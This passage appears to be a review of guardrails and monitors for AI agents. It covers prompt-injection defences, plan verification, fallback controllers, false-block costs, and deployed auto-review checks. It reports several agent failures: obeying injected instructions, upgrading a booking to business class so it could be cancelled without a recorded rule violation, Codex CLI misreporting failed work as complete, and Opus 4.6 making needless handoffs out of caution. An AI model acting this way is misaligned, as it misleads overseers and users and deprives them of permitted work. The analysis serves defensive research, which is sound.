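Unsafe calls fall by a third from the first row to the last (p = 0.007), but almost all of that comes from checking the calls. Adding plan repair lowered the rate by only another 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.614). Each model's rate is a multiple of 0.4%, which fits 250 scenarios per model and not 400, so the rates probably cover only the dangerous scenarios. If so, checking reduced the unsafe runs from 106 to 77 out of 1,000, and repair prevented six more.

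Agents revised their plans only 31 times, which limited how much repair could help. None of the revisions led to a different unsafe call. This is direct evidence against relocation, but with so few attempts the true rate of relocation could still be about 9%. Verma and colleagues don't say how many of the 31 revised plans completed the task.

Task completion was stable, but its level is uncertain. The paper's text gives the 70% to 71% in the table, but a chart in the same paper shows 34% to 38%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even if the higher figures are right, they can't show whether the agent went on to complete blocked tasks, because they combine those tasks with many more in which the guardrail never intervened.

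The type of check mattered more for some models than for others. Checking only Claude Sonnet 4.6's text reduced its unsafe calls from 8.0% to 2.4%, while checking its tool calls reduced them only to 6.8%. Verma and colleagues suggest that when Claude refuses in words, it usually doesn't make the call either. GPT-5.3 still carried out unsafe calls in 14.0% of cases with checks and repair, compared with 16.8% without protection, and better repair can't help with calls that the guardrail fails to flag.

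### Keeping the harmless part of a task

Plan revision made a much larger difference against prompt injection, where most of the task is usually legitimate. TrajGuard ends the run and leaves the legitimate part undone, whereas an agent that revises its plan can drop the injected instruction and finish the rest.

TRIAD, the framework in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, has a separate decision for such cases. (The planner, actor and verifier that Sah and colleagues tested are also called Triad, but the systems are unrelated.) Before each tool call, a guard model reads the user's task, the history of the run and the proposed action. It then chooses one of three decisions:

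- *Proceed* lets the call run.
- *Refuse* is for tasks that are harmful in themselves, and leads the agent to decline without using any more tools.
- *Update* holds the call back and returns a written analysis of what the user wants, what the agent is about to do and where they differ. The agent then revises its plan, and the guard checks it again.

The researchers trained the guard, a 9-billion-parameter model, on runs from rewritten safety benchmarks. They labelled a run "update" if the agent had followed an injected instruction during a legitimate task. GPT-5.4 wrote the feedback. In effect, this turns recorded failures into training examples for a guardrail, while AIR turns them into written rules.

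They tested it on 2,040 combinations of 51 ordinary tasks and 40 attacks. The table shows the results for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B when the attacks were hidden in tool results. ToolSafe is an earlier guardrail that responds to a risky call with a general hint, such as "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls".

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed | Runs that ended in refusal |
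|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| ToolSafe | 10.2% | 16.0% | 51.4% |
| TRIAD, guard before training | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| TRIAD, guard after training | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

All three guardrails stopped most of the attacks, but only the trained guard preserved most of the work. The untrained guard used the same model, the same three decisions and the same number of permitted retries, but it treated partly unsafe plans as entirely harmful. The "update" option therefore made little difference until the guard learned when to use it and what to write.

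Averaged over four agent models and two ways of injecting the instructions, attack success fell from 74.5% to 10.4% and task completion rose from 28.5% to 68.6%. These figures overlap, because an agent can finish the user's task and carry out the attack in the same run. But they still limit what the safe success rate can have been. Without TRIAD, it was at most 25.6%, the share of runs in which the attack failed. With TRIAD, it was at least

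$$68.6\% - 10.4\% = 58.2\%,$$

even if every successful attack happened in a run that also completed the task. Safe success therefore more than doubled.

Long revision loops were rare. In 12,075 checks, the guard issued 1,885 update requests. Of these, 93.4% ended in a decision to proceed or refuse after one revision, and only 2.5% reached the limit of three attempts.

Much of the rise in task completion comes from undoing the damage done by the attacks. The injected text ordered the agent to use only the attacker's tool, so an agent that obeyed usually abandoned the user's task. GPT-5.1 resisted most of the attacks in tool results without help, and TRIAD raised its task completion on those attacks only from 70.4% to 72.8%. The tasks were short, typically needing two tool calls, and the attacks followed two openly worded templates. A subtle instruction in the middle of a long task would be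 harder to separate from the legitimate work.

### Working out a permitted route in advance

TRIAD's agent has to invent a new plan after each objection. Soteria gives the agent a plan that a program has already checked against the rules. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, start by having a language model draft formal rules from a company's policy, which people then check and correct. One airline rule says that an agent may cancel a booking only after confirming that the customer hasn't flown any part of it:

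$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\ \ \exists d \in \text{FlownCheck}:\quad d \prec c\ \land\ d.\text{booking} = c.\text{booking}\ \land\ d.\text{result} = \text{true}.$$

Before every cancellation $c$, a check $d$ of the same booking must have returned true, meaning that no flights have been flown.

When a customer asks to cancel a booking, the model writes a plan as a small program with branches. In one example, the plan looks up the booking and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. Before any tool runs, a verifier examines every path through the plan for missing checks, calls with invalid details, and points where the plan would get stuck. It rejects this plan because one path cancels the booking without checking whether the flight has already been flown. The model then receives the error and tries again.

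The agent sees the remaining steps of the plan as it works. It may depart from them, but a monitor checks each call against the rules. If the agent tries to cancel a booking too early, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. The agent then runs the check, sees that the customer hasn't flown, and cancels the booking, so the block delays the task by one step instead of ending it.

He and colleagues compared Soteria with other guardrails on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks from *τ²-bench*. The table gives safe success rates in percent. The "blocking rules" use Wang and colleagues' rule system, which stops a forbidden call but does not give the agent a plan.

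| Model | Airline: no guardrail | Airline: blocking rules | Airline: Soteria | Shop: no guardrail | Shop: blocking rules | Shop: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 37.7 | 90.4 |

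In the shop, the blocking rules slightly lowered safe success for all four models, while Soteria raised it for each of them. Recovery after blocks can explain only part of Soteria's improvement. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the shop tasks, including seven percentage points with a violation. Making all of those unsafe successes safe would have added only seven points, but Soteria raised safe success by 43.9. The other 36.9 points came from tasks that the unguarded agent hadn't completed.

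Many of those failures were unnecessary transfers to a person. In one task, Opus 4.6 made 11 lookups and identified the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the customer to a person instead of making the exchange, which was permitted. It made unnecessary transfers in 23 shop tasks. Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when, so it helped with excessive caution as well as violations.

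Recovery is clearer in an experiment where He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time. With a plan but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks, but only 38% of all tasks were completed without breaking the rules. With the monitor added, it still completed 62%, all without breaking the rules. The monitor seems to have turned violations into safe successes. They didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it isn't clear how often the agent could have recovered with only the stated reason for the block.

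The comparison with the blocking rules is also less decisive than it looks in the table. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the blocking rules 48.0%, with overlapping 95% intervals. He and colleagues also corrected and added rules while reviewing the results, so the rules may fit these tasks better than they would fit new ones.

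Soteria's zero violations are circular in the same way as Sankar and colleagues' zeros, so a workaround that its rules allow would not count as a violation. In one unguarded run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. Soteria's cancellation rule accepts any booking that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class. Unless another rule stops the upgrade, an agent could upgrade the booking, look it up again, run the check for flown flights and cancel without a recorded violation.

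Strict rules reduced task completion more on 43 longer tasks with files and documents. Opus 4.6 completed 13 of them without a guardrail and eight with Soteria, and Haiku 4.5 went from seven to four. But safe successes rose from five to eight for Opus and from two to four for Haiku. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the rules. For example, one rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes, but a correct file is useful even if the agent skipped that step.

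### Taking over while recovery is still possible

A guardrail has to act while the agent can still take a permitted route. *GuardianAgentBench*, TRIAD and Soteria can usually hold a call back while the agent thinks, but a car keeps moving in the meantime. *From Refusal to Recovery* therefore describes ReGuard, a guardrail with a monitor that predicts later failures and a fallback that chooses safe actions. The researchers trained the two together in simulations, using a small Llama model.

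In the driving test, an agent reads a text description of the road and steers left, right or straight on. Let $\ell(s_t)$ be the distance at time $t$ to the nearest obstacle or road edge, which becomes negative in a crash. The safety of the current situation $z$ is

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is a way of steering from now on. For each way of steering, the formula takes the closest the car ever comes to a crash, then picks the way that keeps this distance largest. If the result is negative, a crash is unavoidable even though the car may not have hit anything yet.

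The monitor estimates a similar value, $Q(z,a)$, for taking the agent's proposed action $a$ now and steering as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\text{action taken} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } Q(z,a) > 0\\ \text{the fallback's choice} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A shopping run from *From Refusal to Recovery* shows why looking ahead matters. A cart contains seven items worth $469.89, and the agent may remove up to five of them to get below a budget of $50. An unguarded agent first removes items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47, which leaves items costing $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99. Removing the two most expensive would still leave a total of $50.99, so the third removal made the budget impossible to meet, even though it looked harmless and lowered the total. A guardrail that estimates $Q$ could reject that removal and delete the $209.99 item instead, while one that waits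 until checkout can only cancel the purchase.

In driving, the researchers compared ReGuard with a classifier trained to detect actions that would immediately cause a crash. The classifier, which could only halt the run, had the lowest crash rate, but its success rate was no higher than the unguarded agent's. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agent models. The paper charts these results without giving exact values.

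The classifier still did little better with a trained fallback. One fallback reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but the classifier switched it on too late. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a good response can't make up for late detection.

When ReGuard's fallback drove for the whole run, it reached the goal 77.3% of the time and crashed or left the road 18.8% of the time. The corresponding rates were 85.2% and 13.2% for a controller given exact positions instead of a text description, and 39.5% and 59.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training.

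In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. But the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so the test mainly measured when it intervened and how well it phrased the advice.

The monitor overestimated its fallback, flagging as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the fallback later failed to recover. The training also requires a simulator that shows what happens after each action, and a measurable distance from failure. Cars and shopping budgets have such a distance, but a refund to an unidentified customer has no obvious equivalent, since the shop's records may look the same whether the money goes to the owner or to an impostor.

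## What added filtering costs

Guardrails sometimes interfere with permitted work, and published estimates of the effect vary widely. One page of rules lowered a coding agent's score by a third but barely affected three others. A customer-service agent completed more of its tasks with a set of blocking checks. Anthropic and OpenAI report that, in real coding sessions, their checks stop fewer than 1% of the harmless or user-approved actions they review. Even at that rate, the stopped actions add up over a long session.

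### Four kinds of cost

Suppose a shop's coding agent has a guardrail against deleting customer data, and a developer asks it to remove expired test accounts. The guardrail could interfere in four ways:

| Cost | What happens to the request | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| False block | An enforced guardrail stops the agent from deleting a test account | Have people review the blocked calls independently, then divide the mistaken blocks by all permitted calls |
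| Over-refusal | The agent declines the job, although nothing stopped it | Count the permitted and possible tasks that the agent refuses or abandons, with and without the guardrail |
| Worse work | The agent finishes, but leaves half of the expired accounts in place to be safe | Score the finished work with hidden tests, or with reviewers who don't know which runs had the guardrail |
| Time and money | The agent does the job properly after a dozen extra checks | Compare time, tokens and fees per run and per correctly finished task |

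A test that measures only one effect of filtering, such as refusals, can miss others. Dai and Wang's rules added little to the price of a run but led to over-refusal in 19.3% of runs. The rewriting model in *RAIL Guard* refused nothing outright but made answers 22% less useful. Runs with the verifiers in *The Verifier Tax* used at least twice as many tokens.

A guardrail can make an agent's work worse in two ways. Its text may distract the model just by lengthening the context, or its content may make the agent too cautious or send it in the wrong direction. To separate these causes, an evaluator can give the agent neutral text of the same length instead. If the agent does equally badly with the neutral text, the length is probably responsible.

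All four measurements need ordinary tasks with no planted problem, which the tests of AgentGuard's rules and AIR's coding guardrails lacked. When most tasks contain a planted problem, an overcautious agent scores well, and its false blocks look rare next to the many correct ones. A random sample of ordinary requests may include very few that resemble a violation, so it helps to add a batch of permitted requests that do, such as the request to delete test accounts. The evaluator should report results for that batch separately, because its error rate will be higher than the rate in everyday use.

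### How small error rates add up

If a guardrail wrongly blocks each permitted call with probability $f$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a run of $n$ calls is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

For a run of 50 calls, a false-block rate of 1% per call affects 39.5% of runs, and a rate of 0.1% affects 4.9%.

The value of that tradeoff depends partly on how often the agent would do harm without the guardrail. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical runs of 50 calls each. It assumes that the guardrail stops 80% of harmful runs and that a single false block ruins a harmless run.

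| Runs that would do harm | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs ruined at 1% per call | Harmless runs ruined at 0.1% per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 391 | 48 |
| 50 | 40 | 375 | 46 |
| 100 | 80 | 355 | 44 |
| 400 | 320 | 237 | 29 |

At the 1% rate, the guardrail ruins more harmless runs than it stops harmful ones unless more than about a third of all runs would do harm. At the 0.1% rate, that threshold is about 6%.

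A harmful run usually does more damage than the loss of a harmless one. If 10 runs in 1,000 would do harm, the guardrail with the 1% rate is worthwhile only if each harmful run is at least 49 times as bad as losing a harmless one. With the 0.1% rate, six times is enough. Either guardrail is easily worthwhile if the harm is a deleted customer database, but not if it is a badly formatted log message.

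False blocks are unlikely to be independent in practice. One badly written condition may match almost every action in a certain kind of job, as AIR's rule against copying system files could for an agent that makes backups. The 1% rate produces an average of half a false block per run. If those blocks come ten to a run, they affect 5% of runs rather than 39.5%.

When errors cluster, most users are therefore unaffected, but the rest can be worse off. Their agent may run into the same faulty rule whichever route it tries, and may do so every time they ask for that kind of work. However, correcting one rule could fix most of the errors. An average per call doesn't show any of this, so evaluators should also report the share of runs affected for each type of task.

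Recovery changes the calculation just as much. If the agent still finishes the job after a share $r$ of false blocks, the share of runs lost is

$$1-\bigl(1-f(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

With a 1% false-block rate and 90% recovery, the share of runs lost is again 4.9%. Teaching an agent to recover from nine in ten false blocks would therefore save as many runs as cutting the guardrail's false-block rate to a tenth. Recovery will probably be less common when false blocks cluster, because acceptable alternatives may trigger the same rule.

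### A rules file that cost one agent a third of its score

Dhuri measured how an instruction-level guardrail affected agents' work on ordinary programming tasks. He built 20 small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control, each with a three-step task. He wrote the tests before any agent ran and hid them from the agents. Each agent worked on an application once with no rules file, once with his 278-word file and once with a neutral file of almost the same length.

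| Agent and model | Applications | Hidden tests passed, no file | With the rules file | With the neutral file | Paired change from the rules file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% | −1.4 points |
| Codex CLI, GPT-6.1 Sol | 12 | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% | −31.2 points |
| Gemini CLI, mainly Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 0.0 points |
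| OpenCode, a DeepSeek model | 12 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% | −2.4 points |

(Gemini CLI's averages don't all cover the same applications, because Dhuri's credit ran out, so the paired change is the better figure.)

One line in the file caused Codex CLI's loss. It made a unique key from the caller mandatory for any operation that might be repeated, such as a payment. The key lets a program recognise a duplicate request and avoid charging a customer twice. A second line required agents to implement exactly what each task asked for, and a third required them to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

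Codex CLI applied the key requirement to operations for which the task hadn't mentioned one, such as issuing a user's access credentials. The hidden tests called these operations without a key, so the new code rejected the calls. Codex CLI's own tests supplied the key and passed. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the work was complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The other three agents prioritized the task.

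No guardrail blocked an action here and no agent refused a request, so a count of false blocks and refusals would have shown no loss. The neutral file didn't harm Codex CLI's performance, so the file's length can't explain the loss. Dhuri accepts that the agent's reading is defensible and that the hidden tests reflect his own reading. A team that wanted keys on every repeatable operation might even have preferred the agent's version, but any other team would have received software that rejected valid requests, along with a confident report of success.

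Dhuri wrote this file by hand, but a generated rule could easily have the same fault. For instance, a rule that Dai and Wang's system learned from a double payment might have no exception for operations that don't need a key.

The size of the loss is less certain than its cause. Codex CLI scored lower on six of the 12 applications, and the 11 steps with misleading reports came from only four applications, because later steps built on the first. Dhuri also ran each combination only once, so he can't say how often the agent would read the line this way again.

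The test had little chance of detecting a benefit from the rules file, because all 31 possible bugs that automatic checks flagged across the finished applications were false alarms. With Claude Code, the rules file added only about 3 cents to the 78 cents spent per application, and the neutral file added about the same. But Codex CLI used around 24,000 more tokens per application with the rules file than with the neutral one.

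#### The error in the runs with a gate

Dhuri also gave three of the agents tasks with a temptation, such as a forbidden way around a refused request. In most of these tasks, he put a *gate* between the agent and a simulated service. The gate was a fixed filter that blocked listed requests without consulting a model. He planned to run the agents with and without the gate, both when they had no file and when they had the rules file, but an error in his script left the gate on in all of these runs.

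As a result, the experiment can't show whether the rules file changes what agents do when nothing stops them. Agents attempted a forbidden request in three of 45 runs without a file and two of 45 with the rules file, and the gate blocked them all. With the neutral file, which Dhuri tested only without the gate, such requests reached the service in seven of 45 runs. Comparing the neutral file with the other two conditions therefore mixes the effect of the gate with the effect of the file. The hidden-test scores come from separate tasks that had no gate, so the error doesn't affect them.

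### Prohibitions, instructions and irrelevant rules

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang and colleagues argue that prohibitions help coding agents, while positive instructions distract them. The paper was titled *Do Agent Rules Shape or Distort?* when it first appeared in April 2026.

The experiment in which random rules files matched expert-chosen ones also tested five other kinds of file. It used 58 bug-fixing tasks that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had solved once or twice in three attempts, so that rules could either improve or worsen its results.

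| Rules file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Expert-chosen rules | 63.8% |
| Random rules files | 63.8% |
| Popular rules files | 60.3% |
| Rules for the wrong kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the right kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files already in Claude Code's format | 56.9% |

Irrelevant and scrambled rules did about as well as relevant ones, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that any rules file makes the agent more careful. None of the seven files individually scored significantly higher than no file, so their argument relies on all seven scoring higher, which would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

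But all seven comparisons use the same 58 runs without rules, so one unlucky set of runs would make every file look helpful. In a second experiment, with three runs per task, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules. It beat that score with only two of the seven files. The evidence that random rules help is therefore weak, but the study found no sign that long files hurt, since success stayed between 59% and 67% as the number of rules rose from zero to 50.

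To compare types of rule, Zhang and colleagues removed one rule at a time from a set of 18 and measured the success rate on 35 tasks. Removing any of three prohibitions lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points. Removing any of four positive instructions, such as "follow code style" and "handle edge cases", raised it by more than five. Removing any of the other 11 rules made little difference. The largest change was a drop of 20 points, or seven tasks, when they removed the rule against refactoring unrelated code.

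This pattern is suggestive, but it depends on the cut-off for counting an effect. It is statistically significant with a cut-off of five points and disappears with a cut-off of ten. One of the helpful prohibitions, the rule against installing new software, also did badly in another test. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent only that rule, it failed four of 17 tasks it had previously solved reliably. It failed about two of them on a rerun without any rules, so chance could account for much of this result too.

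Dhuri's result fits the pattern, since the line that misled Codex CLI was a positive instruction. AgentGuard's adverse effects also fit, since they were most common among rules that often tell the agent to verify something before continuing. But nobody has compared the same rule written as a prohibition and as a positive instruction, so the safest conclusion is that instructions that add work deserve closer checking than those that only forbid something.

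### Deciding in advance how much loss is acceptable

A loss that isn't statistically significant, such as AgentGuard's seven-point drop in completed work, may still be large, because a small study's data can be consistent with both no loss and a large one. Dhuri addressed this with a non-inferiority test, which sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and passes a guardrail only if the confidence interval excludes any greater loss.

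He set the limit of five percentage points for the four agents together. The table also applies it to three other comparisons, although nobody had set it for them in advance.

| Comparison | Change in points (95% interval) | Evidence of any loss? | Is the loss under five points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard, legitimate work completed | −7.0 (−17.0 to +3.0) | Not significant | Unclear |
| Dhuri, all four agents | −7.7 (−13.4 to −2.6) | Yes | Unclear |
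| Dhuri, without Codex CLI | −1.3 (−3.9 to +0.6) | Not significant | Yes |
| Dhuri, Codex CLI only | −31.2 (−53.2 to −11.3) | Yes | No |

Neither AgentGuard's loss nor the loss for Dhuri's agents without Codex CLI is statistically significant, but only the second interval excludes a loss of more than five points. The loss across all four of Dhuri's agents is clearly real, yet he had to call his test inconclusive because the true figure could be above or below five points. The three-agent result in the third row is also weaker than it looks, since he could only decide to leave out Codex CLI after seeing that it was the exception.

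The limit on lost capability should reflect how much harm the guardrail prevents. If it prevents one accident in every 100 runs, and an accident is as bad as failing to complete three jobs, then the guardrail does more harm than good when it lowers the completion rate by more than three percentage points.

Strict limits need large experiments. Suppose an agent completes a share $p$ of its tasks, the guardrail really costs nothing, and the researchers want an 80% chance of ruling out a loss greater than $m$. If the runs are independent, they need about

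$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{m^2}$$

runs in each condition. With $p = 50\%$ and $m = 5$ points, that is 1,568 runs with the guardrail and 1,568 without it. Dai and Wang had 300 of each. Running the same tasks in both conditions can reduce the number, but repeating a few tasks many times doesn't help as much as adding new ones.

### When blocking an action saves the task

Guardrails can also help agents complete more work, as the checks on legal moves that Lou and colleagues generated did in games. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a similar gain in customer service, using the airline tasks of *τ²-bench*, where the tools accept many changes that the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed with the small model GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

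Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. If the agent calls the cancellation tool, it cancels the booking and fails the task. If a gate blocks the call, the booking stays in place, and the agent can still explain the policy and finish with the correct data.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand from the airline's policy. The gates check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before changing it. Each gate is a short program that reads the proposed tool call and the current data. If it rejects the call, it gives the agent a reason.

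Each of the 50 tasks ran five times with the gates and five times without. The first row gives the results for all tasks, and the other rows split the tasks by whether a gate ever blocked a call.

| Tasks | GPT-4o-mini, no gates | GPT-4o-mini, with gates | GPT-5.2, no gates | GPT-5.2, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.6% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| A gate blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
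| No gate blocked anything | 46.7% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 74.4% |

The gain for GPT-4o-mini appeared again in a second experiment with 15 new runs per task, at almost the same size (from 30.8% to 43.1%). The agent also became more consistent, succeeding five times out of five on 26% of tasks, up from 8%. For GPT-5.2, the 95% interval on the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and there was no second experiment.

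Most of the gain came from tasks where the gates blocked something, which is consistent with the blocks causing it. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts because the gate checks the database instead of relying on the customer's account. No group without the gates succeeded more than once in 16 attempts.

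However, these tasks aren't typical of what an airline's customers ask for. Many involve a request that the policy forbids, so blocking an action is often enough to preserve the correct final state. On eight tasks chosen for this kind of failure, the gain was 30 points, compared with 12.4 on the full benchmark. An airline whose customers mostly ask for permitted changes would probably see a gain smaller than 12.4 points, and might see a loss.

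#### Where the gates were wrong

Reddy and colleagues also checked individual blocks, counting a block as mistaken if the reference solution makes the change that the gate rejected. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy bookings, that wasn't part of the main set. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed each gate from the five.

| Gate | Blocks | Mistaken blocks | Change in success without the gate |
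|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 20 | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | +6 points |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, even though people had written it and could test it on the same tasks. The overall success rate rose, so it would have hidden this. The other errors may matter less, because when the read-before-changing gate stops a correct change, the agent only needs to look up the record and try again. Looking up the record doesn't help when the baggage gate miscalculates the allowance.

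Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. The gate's perfect record supports this, but removing it lowered success by only two points, which is hard to reconcile with an improvement of more than 12 points. Removing the passenger gate raised success by four points, even though that gate never made a mistake, so these small changes may be mostly noise.

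In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept hitting a gate without finding a permitted plan, and all five attempts failed. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks where the gates blocked calls. In the shop, gates added little because the tools already reject many forbidden changes. One faulty gate also blocked corrected attempts that the tool would have accepted. Success on eight shop tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates, a difference small enough to be chance.

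The researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they used to write them, so new tasks might reveal more mistakes. They also didn't test a prompt that states the same rules forcefully, or a block that gives no reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the explanation rather than the block.

*EviACT* (2026) separates these two effects for a system that repairs software bugs. The system checks whether the agent has found the likely source of the bug, whether the repaired program builds, and whether it passes tests. In one version the agent must pass each check before it can continue, and in the other it receives the same results as advice. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the enforced version solved 81.0% of 300 bugs, compared with 72.7% for the advisory version, and cost less per bug. The checks concern the quality of the repair rather than forbidden actions, but they show that an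 agent can ignore useful information unless it is blocked from continuing.

### False blocks in deployed coding agents

Benchmarks can't show how often guardrails interrupt everyday work. The best figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both use a model to review risky actions by their coding agents. These reviewers follow policies set by the companies and their users, so they aren't generated in the same sense as AgentGuard's or AIR's guardrails, but they involve the same tradeoff on real requests.

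Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on an agent's actions. Fixed rules exempt reading files and editing the current project. For other actions, a model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, biased towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the action again with more reasoning. Most actions never reach this second stage, which saves time and tokens.

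| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data thefts missed, of 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If errors were independent, the first stage alone would wrongly interrupt almost 99% of runs with 50 checked calls, while both stages together would wrongly interrupt about 18%. However, the two stages together miss more of the dangerous actions than the first alone. With only 52 real cases, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

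False blocks could still outnumber correct ones. If one checked call in 1,000 were dangerous, the full system would block about eight dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. Anthropic relies on the agent recovering from blocks to make this tolerable. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one, but gives no recovery rate.

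OpenAI's reviewer for Codex works in a similar way. Most of the agent's actions run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can affect, and the reviewer considers only requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the results with 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 run inside the sandbox without review.
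- 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven.
- After four of the seven denials the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after three it stops and asks the user.

The reviewer therefore denies about 0.9% of the actions it sees and 0.07% of all actions. A run of 50 independent actions would have a 36% chance of at least one denial at the first rate and a 3.4% chance at the second. Anthropic doesn't state whether its 10,000 calls include those that its fixed rules would have allowed anyway, so its 0.4% can't be compared with either of OpenAI's figures.

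OpenAI's 0.9% also differs from a true false-block rate, because Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had approved, and users often approve dangerous ones. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones, and 86% approved it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same requests. OpenAI's reviewer may likewise have been right to deny some of the actions that users had approved.

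Anthropic has strengthened its check since publishing the 0.4% figure. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the system, Anthropic gave the check more information about the projects it protects, and the check's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no new false-block rate, so it is unclear whether the stronger check interrupts users more often. The extra information might have reduced both kinds of error.

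Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a block. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, mistakes alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls.

Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the automatic check submit about 25% more code changes. It doesn't describe a comparison group, and teams that adopt the feature early may differ from those that don't. Many of these customers would otherwise have approved actions by hand, so the gain is weak evidence of how much the check hinders an agent that would otherwise run without one.

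Users may turn off a guardrail that blocks too many legitimate actions, and it then prevents no failures. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. OpenAI accepted that its code-review agent would miss some problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because users bypass tools that are slow or noisy.

A false block does less harm if the user can correct it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can approve one retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied, although the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow an override. This works only if somebody is there to respond. When Claude Code runs unattended, three blocks in a row end the session, so a series of false blocks that would delay a developer by a minute during the day can mean losing a whole night's work.
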